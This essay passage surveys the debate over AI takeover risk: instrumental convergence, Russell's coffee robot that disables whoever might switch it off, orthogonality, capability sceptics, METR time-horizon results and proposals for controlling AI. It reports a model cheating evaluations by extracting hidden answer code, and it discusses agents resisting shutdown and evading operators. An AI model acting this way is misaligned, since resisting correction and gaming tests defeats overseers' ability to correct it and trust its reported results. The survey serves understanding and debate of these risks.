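LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador gave their reasons in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019). They describe intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but say it does not supply the goal. Animals have a survival instinct, they argue, because natural selection favoured those that survived and reproduced. AI never went through natural selection, so it had no need to evolve such an instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

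LeCun and Zador think people connect intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped individuals win social rank among our often violent primate ancestors. Other intelligent species behave differently. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that seeking dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

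This argument is better than simply asserting that robots will be friendly. If intelligence produced a desire to rule, the cleverest animals of both sexes should show it, and they don't. The argument also removes the most popular reason for fear, the film plot in which a computer becomes intelligent enough to resent its masters.

But LeCun and Zador's argument doesn't contradict Bostrom, who also holds that intelligence doesn't determine a machine's goals. Omohundro's chess robot has no goal of dominating anyone, but it resists being switched off so that it can keep playing chess. LeCun and Zador needed to show that a machine wouldn't adopt dangerous aims as a means to a harmless one, and their article barely touches on this. Commenters raised the point as soon as LeCun posted the article on Facebook.

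### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell replied there with the example of a robot whose only reward, worth 1, comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that would switch off the human. If the chance of being switched off is *p*, the robot can expect a reward of 1 − *p* when it leaves the button alone and 1 when it presses it. Pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Russell stressed that this requires no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power.

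Zador questioned whether pressing the button is the best solution, since killing humans is risky for a robot that is not all-powerful. People may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without "some safeguard terms in the objective", which would be like building cars without brakes.

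Both replies assume that pressing the button reduces the robot's expected payoff from 1 to 1 − *c*, either through the risk of retaliation or through a penalty in its objective. The robot will then leave the human alone as long as *c* is greater than *p*. Russell answered that he had only described a case in which pressing the button did not reduce the payoff. That case is enough to prove his point that self-preservation does not need an instinct, but we can infer little from it about robots that anyone would build.

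Each safeguard covers only what its designers thought of. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he wrote that an all-powerful robot need not kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell pointed out that people also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. A penalty for hurting humans would not stop a robot from shielding its switch. Richard Mallah, who joined the discussion, added that there are too many such exceptions to list, and that companies are under pressure to sell AI before they have made it safe enough.

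LeCun also noted that the robot has no more reason to preserve itself once the coffee has arrived. This is true of a single errand, but an agent instructed to keep a shop's orders coming in never finishes its task. He also thought a second machine, built only to neutralise a rogue one, would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. That might work, though somebody would have to specify the second machine's objective correctly. Finally, he argued that even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. A system with copies on many computers would be harder to attack in this way.

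LeCun's best point was that engineers can correct a machine's objective directly, whereas parents and lawmakers can shape people's goals only from outside, through teaching and punishment. Engineers don't have to foresee every problem if they can update the objective when one appears. LeCun, who worked for Facebook, said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, once it saw the harmful effects. Russell took the same story as proof of his own view, because a sophisticated company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were partly right. Facebook failed to foresee the harm, but it could still change the objective because the software did nothing to prevent it. Engineers have less direct access to the goals of today's general-purpose systems than LeCun suggested, since they can retrain a model but cannot find its goal and rewrite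 it like a line in a program.

LeCun also said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. He said that engineers trained a system towards an objective, and the system then carried out its task without regard to that objective. His first claim is out of date, now that companies sell AI agents. His second is still a serious difficulty for Russell, whose calculation applies only to a system that pursues a goal while it works. Training can give a model useful habits without giving it an overall goal.

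Bengio, who acted as a mediator, thought the two sides disagreed mainly about whether people could handle badly aligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not risk humanity's existence even at those odds. Bengio was not sure that the problem was solvable, but he thought it reasonable to expect a solution in time. He also worried that someone might unleash a dangerous system through stupidity or greed, a possibility neither side had discussed much.

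LeCun eventually proposed points on which they might agree: nobody can predict every effect of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, and people must change them when bad effects emerge. He thought they really disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing a system that had a bad objective, resisted modification and was powerful enough to threaten humanity. He held that existential threats have to be designed as such. Russell replied that nobody designed climate change, which many regard as a nearly existential threat. A later assessment, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, found a good deal of confusion on all sides and doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind.

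### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon accept that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They attribute both claims to those who warn about AI, but deny that the claims together imply a threat to humanity, because "intelligence" means something different in each.

Müller and Cannon argue that a machine would need *general* intelligence, like human intelligence but greater, to escape human control. The claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal, however, is about *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has. People can also ask whether a goal is worth having, and sometimes they give it up. Müller and Cannon ask why a superintelligence that exceeds people in virtually every mental ability would be unable to see that making paperclips is not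 worth a massacre.

The obvious answer is that the machine might have only instrumental intelligence, but they reply that such a machine would not be dangerous in the way the argument requires. A chess program has no information about electricity supplies or even its own workings. To become a threat, it would have to consider its situation beyond the game, and a machine that can do that should also be able to question its goal. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a vastly improved Go program could work out that killing all humans would help it win, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go.

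*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) makes the point about chess more bluntly. It argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the possibilities its designers defined, so no amount of computing power would lead a chess program to resist being unplugged. This is a sound reply to Omohundro if his robot is an ordinary chess program, but it doesn't apply well to an agent whose designers have given it a web browser and a bank account, because that agent's possibilities already include much of the world.

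The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for the argument. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goal, but asks what standard it would use to judge that goal. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It still has its old goal while it is deciding, so it will judge each option by how many paperclips would result, and will normally keep the goal it has. It could understand why people object to killing without counting the objection as a reason not to kill.

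Häggström accepts that threats or bargains could change a paperclip maximiser's goal. It would adopt a new goal, for example, if a more powerful machine promised to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return and threatened to destroy every paperclip it found if the maximiser refused. He also leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that a superintelligence might discover and act on.

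His reply works for a machine that has one clear, fixed goal and judges everything by it. He admits that people are not like this and may not have final goals at all. Training might produce systems that are equally muddled, and then Müller and Cannon's question about reflection would apply to them. But reflection would not guarantee safety either. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might come to accept those arguments. They also say they could be wrong, and that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could still do very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

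### How far convergence goes

Gallow tests Bostrom's second thesis with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants that nobody designed her desires, so they are a random draw from all possible desires. He then asks which choices would be rational for her.

Gallow first argues that even if resources would be useful for Sia to *have*, it doesn't follow that she would be rational to *pursue* them. People often confuse these two claims. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, if Sia only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, she would be foolish to stop and develop advanced technology first. Some people have told Gallow that such efforts would have few downsides for a superintelligence. He answers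 that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this assumes knowledge of her desires that nobody has.

When Sia has two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. With three or more, some options become more likely than others, but each keeps a probability of at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, where *n* is the number of options. That minimum is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four. Gallow finds only three general biases in Sia's choices.

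Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. Gallow measures this by squaring the probability of each possible outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. An option with a guaranteed outcome scores 1, and one with two equally likely outcomes scores about 0.71. Sia values a gamble at the average of its possible outcomes, which tends to be middling, while she might love or hate a guaranteed outcome. Guaranteed outcomes are therefore more often her first choice, and also more often her last.

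She also leans towards choices that give her more choices later. Suppose she sees five prizes on five successive days, and the game ends as soon as she takes one. If her desires are random, the first prize is her favourite only one time in five, so she will usually wait. In many situations she also leans towards keeping her present desires, for the reason Häggström gives. Keeping present desires is the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow largely confirms.

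Gallow shows that having more choices can differ from having better odds of survival or more power. In his example, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she faces the same decision again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires will often prefer to play. He concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false", with some grains of truth that do not make catastrophe the default outcome.

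Gallow's argument depends heavily on Sia's desires being drawn at random. They cover every detail of the world, including her own actions, so she is as likely to dislike pressing Russell's button for its own sake as to like it. People who give an AI a task usually specify a result and say little about the means, so their goals are closer to the coffee robot's. Gallow has shown that convergence does not follow from rationality alone, but not that it is rare among the goals people would actually give to machines. He acknowledges that a system trained for a task might be more likely to want that task than some random thing, but sets this aside for the sake of argument. Such training could produce modest aims, like delivering the milk, or long-running ones that more resources would help achieve.

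Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent has no general need to preserve its goals. They reason that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. Häggström could reply that the agent still has the goal when it decides whether to allow the change. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument also requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If it means making success more likely, for instance, any action that helped even slightly would count. Knowing that seizing a power station would promote an agent's goal would then give little reason to expect the agent to seize it.

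### Which steps survive

Sceptics largely accept that specifying an AI's goals is difficult, so this part of the argument has held up best. In the 2019 exchange, LeCun wrote that designing good objectives is hard, and Zador wrote that aligning AI with human values is not a solved problem. Neither thinks the difficulty is likely to be fatal.

Instrumental convergence holds in a narrower form than Omohundro and Bostrom gave it. A system that plans in the real world, pursues a long-running goal and has no strong enough reason to leave its controls alone would have grounds to resist being switched off. It would not need an evolved instinct to do so. The examples of elephants and orangutans therefore count against the idea of a machine that wants power for its own sake, which many people imagine when they hear the warnings, but not against this narrower argument. The claim that almost *any* goal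 leads to power-seeking does not hold up under Gallow's analysis, and neither does Bostrom's "default outcome", at least as a conclusion from pure reasoning.

Good's intelligence explosion would increase the danger, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Philosophy can do least to settle the last step, that people could not correct a more capable system, because the answer depends on which goals training produces and on how well people monitor and restrain the systems they release. Carlsmith's two 40% premises concern these questions, and changing both to 10% would lower his overall estimate to about 0.3%.

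## The objection that AI is far from capable enough

Carlsmith's first premise was that people will be able to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. If they can't, the goals such a system would have hardly matter. Ng's 2015 remark about overpopulation on Mars rested on doubt about this premise, and later sceptics have given more detailed reasons for that doubt. They think large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never match people however much companies spend on them, though few claim that no machine ever will.

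### What text leaves out

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, in huge amounts of text. LeCun thinks this teaches it too little about the world. He supports this with a calculation, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A typical model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At about three bytes each, that is somewhat less than 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 100 terabytes by sight alone. LeCun concludes that training only on text will never produce human-level AI.

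The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of learning. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, and children born blind learn to reason well. Companies also now train models on images as well as text, and reward them for solving coding and mathematics problems. Even if LeCun is right about text, he could therefore be wrong about the systems companies now sell.

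LeCun's other claim is about planning. He thinks a machine needs a world model, which is the ability to predict what will happen, to compare possible actions before choosing one. Someone carrying a full glass, for example, can foresee what will happen if she tilts it. A language model instead produces one token after another, and in lectures since 2023 he has argued that its errors therefore accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of sending the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would stay on course only 37% of the time.

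The formula holds only if errors are independent and nothing repairs them. A coding agent repairs some of its errors by running its program and trying again when the program crashes, which helps explain why agents now complete tasks that require many thousands of tokens.

LeCun conceded part of this in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*, he said that language models excel at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world is much less predictable. Nobody has built a robot that can do a new task without training, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, although a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. This evidence is stronger than the calculation about the child because anyone can check it.

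LeCun remains confident in his conclusion. In a clip that circulated in September, reproduced in *Yann LeCun considère les craintes d'une "IA-pocalypse" ou d'une extinction de l'humanité*, he said there was "absolutely no way in hell" that just enlarging language models would produce human-level intelligence. He expects AI to reach the level of a rat and then a dog first. He also has a commercial interest in being right. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs.

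### Marcus and the software around the model

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough on their own. They learn which outputs are plausible, but a plausible answer can be false. Traditional software can apply explicit rules correctly every time, but it breaks down in situations its programmers did not foresee. Marcus wants to combine the two, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. He made the case in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", a March 2022 article in the magazine Nautilus.

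By November 2026 he was arguing that the companies had adopted his approach without admitting it. In an interview published on 7 November, which Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) discusses, he said that they had been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023. This surrounding software, which engineers call a harness, carries out the model's requests, controls its permissions and selects the information it receives. The harness of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, which the company accidentally published in March, contained more than 500,000 lines of code. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of this code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

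That percentage doesn't show how much of the work the harness does, because the model's abilities are stored in numerical settings, which aren't counted as lines of code. But even if Marcus is right, his point does little to reassure anyone worried about a takeover. An agent that breaks into a bank has the same effect whether its skill comes from the network or from the software around it. Marcus objected to relying on neural networks alone, and companies can get round that objection by building hybrids.

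Marcus himself still fears AI, partly because he thinks it is unreliable. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he says he does not worry much about extinction, because humans are too resilient and too widely spread, but he calls what the leading companies are doing "incredibly dangerous". A month later he warned that AI would cost lives, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

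### Mistaking a test for an ability

Mitchell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks criticise the way people judge progress. In her 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think", Mitchell describes four fallacies. One is assuming that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence, which she likens, repeating an old joke, to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. Another is assuming that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines. Chess, for example, is hard for people and easy for computers, while clearing a table is the reverse.

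She also warns against misleading names. If researchers call a test "reading comprehension", people will assume that a program understands what it reads if it passes, though it may have found a shortcut. The last fallacy is to assume that intelligence is only in the brain, when human thinking may depend on having a body. She was still sceptical when CBS News asked her about the warnings in September 2026.

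In a 2017 essay on predictions about AI, Brooks described the related mistake of inferring a machine's competence from its performance, as people do with each other. When a person describes a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park, we can safely assume that she also knows roughly how far someone can throw a Frisbee and that nobody can eat one. A program in 2017 could produce the same caption without knowing either of these things.

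Today's chatbots can easily answer Brooks's questions about Frisbees, but his principle has held up better than that example. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of the GPT-6.2 Astra model that OpenAI released in November 2026, Mowshowitz writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. A human expert who could solve such problems would rarely have that difficulty. Brooks has also maintained his doubts about physical skill, arguing in 2025 that humanoid robots would not learn dexterity from current methods because engineers train them largely on video and have little comparable data about touch.

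The fallacies are good reasons to doubt that a test score shows general intelligence. But some first steps do lead to further advances, so the fallacies can't show where progress will stop, and finding out requires measurement.

### How long a task can AI complete?

The most influential measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its researchers took more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and paid skilled professionals to do most of them as fast as they could. They had AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating its chance of success to the time a human needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours.

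*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon then grew faster. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours that winter, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Its writer had thought 24 hours the most likely figure for the end of 2026, but soon considered this too low.

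In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that the test tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Testing long tasks is expensive because it means paying an expert to spend days on each one. Researchers had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January, and had estimated the times for the rest. Changing the tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes, though the model was the same.

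In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that a 12-hour horizon measures how difficult tasks are for people, not how long an AI can do any job unsupervised, as is often assumed. An agent usually finishes the tasks much faster than people do. The hours are also based on people new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, so an experienced employee might need far less time. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which isn't true of most jobs. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons there were of very different lengths.

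A 50% success rate is also too low for most purposes. According to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability was only 25 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR has not tried to estimate a horizon at 99% reliability, which would be closer to what people expect of an airline or a bank. Doing so would require many more tasks.

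Cheating makes the figures still harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, although finding the hidden code also takes some ability.

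On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did much worse where success depended on judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best when a computer can check the answer at once, and nobody can check a choice of research direction that quickly.

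### A test designed to resist memorisation

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure whether a system can work out something new instead of recalling what it has seen. Each early puzzle gives a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, which the system must find and apply. Chollet has called language models a dead end for reaching AGI. Afifi-Sabet repeats this view in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* and adds that no language model has come close to the target on his benchmark.

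That was no longer true by the autumn of 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had verified scores of about 98% on the original version. In March it released ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model at the time scored 0.5%. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness.

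Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working information. Marcus can fairly cite this as evidence that the surrounding software matters a great deal. But Chollet had designed the test to expose a weakness he thought language models could not overcome, and it went from almost completely defeating every model in March to being nearly solved within six months. The foundation said the result did not make Astra an AGI, which is consistent with Mitchell's warning. Passing the test shows that a system can learn unfamiliar games, but what else it can learn still has to be tested.

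### Benchmarks against ordinary work

In the autumn of 2026 sceptics gained better evidence from inside the companies. OpenAI reported that its coding agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the figure was 35%, up from 13%. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models. OpenAI's researchers said people had supplied most of the main ideas behind its latest models, and thought they were still better than AI at choosing what to investigate, though one doubted this would last.

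Ramez Naam, the technologist who in 2015 listed AI researchers who weren't worried, used these data to attack the forecasts in detail. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he finds that agents can succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's trend to the newest models are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

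His comparison shows that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how reliably agents do real work, though the size of the gap depends partly on the success rate he required. At OpenAI, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate only from 46% to 35%, so agents often fail for reasons that have little to do with length. When success falls that slowly, requiring 80% success limits the horizon to very short tasks, but at 50% the same agents can handle tasks of around two hours.

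The slow growth is even harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that its researchers may give agents different work as the models improve. If that work is harder, the agents' success rate may stay flat while their ability rises.

After four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR (2026) concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training.

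Both findings can be true, because an assistant that reliably does nine-minute tasks, hundreds of times a day, could speed up a researcher considerably without being able to replace her. METR found that Anthropic's staff mostly used AI this way. Staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

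The 1.9 figure has its own weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites two economists who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

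### Checking old forecasts

Both sides have made claims specific enough to check. The claims below come from well-known members of each camp, so they are not a random sample. AI 2027 is a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. SWE-bench is a set of real software faults for AI to repair.

| Who and when | Claim | Outcome |
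|---|---|---|
| Musk, November 2014 | AI could cause "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most | Ten years passed without an AI disaster |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI would outperform radiologists within five years, perhaps ten, so people should stop training them | Hospitals still train and employ them in 2026 |
| LeCun, January 2022 | However powerful it became, a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | GPT-4 could explain this a little over a year later |
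| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning was "hitting a wall" | Systems built on it improved greatly, though with more conventional software around them |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | The best model would score 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | The best score was about 75% |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | An 80% time horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026 |

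LeCun's claim failed most clearly. He chose a fact so obvious that he thought nobody would write it down, and models learned it from text anyway. Marcus's position is partly defensible because he was criticising neural networks on their own and had recommended a hybrid. But a reader who took his title literally in 2022 would have been badly unprepared for the next four years. Both men had found real weaknesses but wrongly treated them as permanent.

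Musk and Hinton made the opposite mistake. Musk's wording was vague, but nothing that happened by 2024 fits it well. Hinton was talking in 2016 about software that reads scans, not about a takeover, and he had some reason for optimism. But he overlooked the rest of a radiologist's job, which includes talking to other doctors and deciding what to do about an unclear result. He inferred competence in an occupation from performance on a task, an inference that Brooks criticised in 2017. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly.

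How accurate AI 2027 looks depends on the measure used. When GPT-5 appeared, one commenter in the LessWrong thread took its 25-minute horizon as strong evidence against the scenario's steepest curve, and thought no model could reach four hours that year. None did, but Mythos Preview reached four hours only a few months late. The scenario predicted that by November 2026 agents would complete tasks that take people months. Naam considers that more than 100 times too high for real research. Mowshowitz instead compares how much AI speeds up AI research. By that measure, he writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the twofold acceleration at Anthropic puts reality several months ahead of the scenario.

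People who warn about AI have also underestimated it. Mowshowitz recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Those who warn have forecast test scores fairly well, and sometimes too low, but they have been worse at predicting how soon better scores would lead to changes in a hospital or the world. Sceptics have often been wrong about what language models could not do, but right that success on a test translates slowly and unevenly into useful work.

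The latest warnings are mostly of the kind with the poorer record. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several from November. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all". Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster could kill very large numbers of people or a government could be overthrown. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, though she wants much more and better evidence. Most people who share their fears expect such dangers to be a few years away. Cotra and Christiano are married to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers.

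### Why a failed "never" is not a forecast of takeover

GPT-4 explained what happens to an object on a moving table, which showed that LeCun had been wrong about what a machine could learn from text, but not that GPT-4 could run a power grid or would try to. Each time an AI passes a supposed limit, there is one less reason to think a takeover impossible. But a takeover requires much greater capability, and according to Bengio and colleagues, an AI would also need a harmful propensity and an opportunity.

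METR's tasks don't test that capability directly. The agent gets clear instructions and nobody tries to stop it. An AI that resisted human control would have to pursue a plan for weeks or months, deal with people working against it, and keep its computers powered. A programmer can use an agent that succeeds half the time, because she can discard the failures. An agent trying to evade its operators might be discovered the first time it failed. But if its failures went unnoticed, it could easily try again thousands of times, and then even a low success rate would be enough.

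An AI also wouldn't need every human skill to take over. LeCun is right that robots are clumsy, but an AI could do enormous damage through computers alone, or pay people to do the physical work. Its remaining weaknesses matter for safety only if a takeover requires the skills it lacks. Poor judgement might lead an AI to attempt something reckless and get caught, or it might lead a well-meaning agent with access to a hospital's systems to shut down the wrong one. Better judgement would make such accidents less likely, but it would also make a hostile system harder to catch.

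## The objection that people and institutions will stay in charge

Many sceptics point out that however capable an AI becomes, somebody still has to give it a job and the passwords that go with it. They accept that AI will keep improving, but expect people to decide where to use it, what it may access and when to stop it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

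Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a category in which they include electricity and the internet. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that they are "not AI skeptics" and expect AI to transform mental work much as machines transformed physical work, but over decades. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough. They present this as the most likely sort of future but give no probability.

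### Why AI may spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide what people often call "AI progress" into invention, innovation and adoption. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and it spreads only as fast as people change their habits, workplaces and laws. A method can therefore improve enormously in a year when hospitals hardly change.

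Safety is one reason for the delay. The two had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old, because nobody can easily foresee how a complex model will fail. The healthcare software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

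Reorganising work also takes time. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. AI systems can also be slow to learn on the job. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades because their developers could not risk crashes to train them.

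Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument about slow adoption would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. That makes it harder to refute than LeCun's and Marcus's predictions about what language models would never do, because test scores cannot disprove it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, disputes the argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, where slow adoption is the first of six claims it rejects.

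Slow adoption protects only against dangers that come from widespread use. It gives regulators time to see what goes wrong in the first hospitals to use a product before the rest buy it. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so the pace of adoption made no difference. The companies that build AI also adopt it very quickly. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and an intelligence explosion would start inside such a company.

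### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate. They think power is what matters, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. AI adds to those tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that AI will be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who work with its help.

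Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared disaster as happening in two steps, in which AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and that power then leads to loss of control. Many of those who warn of this expect a very capable system to gain power whatever people do, so they concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, but they want to deny AI systems the power.

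Speed is the obvious difficulty, as Wiener saw in 1960. A person who teams up with a chess program can do little better than accept its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few real tasks are like chess. Where speed matters, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts, and people supervise the whole system. They also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters because a system that could persuade its supervisors could get past even careful ones.

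The distinction between ability and power is useful, since a capable system can still be denied the power to act. But customers buy AI agents to do things for them. An assistant can't book a trip without access to a calendar, a bank card and an email account, so companies have a commercial reason to gradually give agents more power.

### Jobs that consist of controlling AI

One might expect Narayanan and Kapoor to want a human to approve every decision an AI makes. They don't, because they think the human would either become a rubber stamp or lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods from older kinds of engineering:

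- Auditors test a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring software calls in a person when the system behaves unexpectedly.
- Each system gets only the access its task requires, a rule known as least privilege.
- Designers make actions reversible where they can.
- Circuit breakers stop everything when some measure passes a set limit, as on stock markets, where regulators added new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010.

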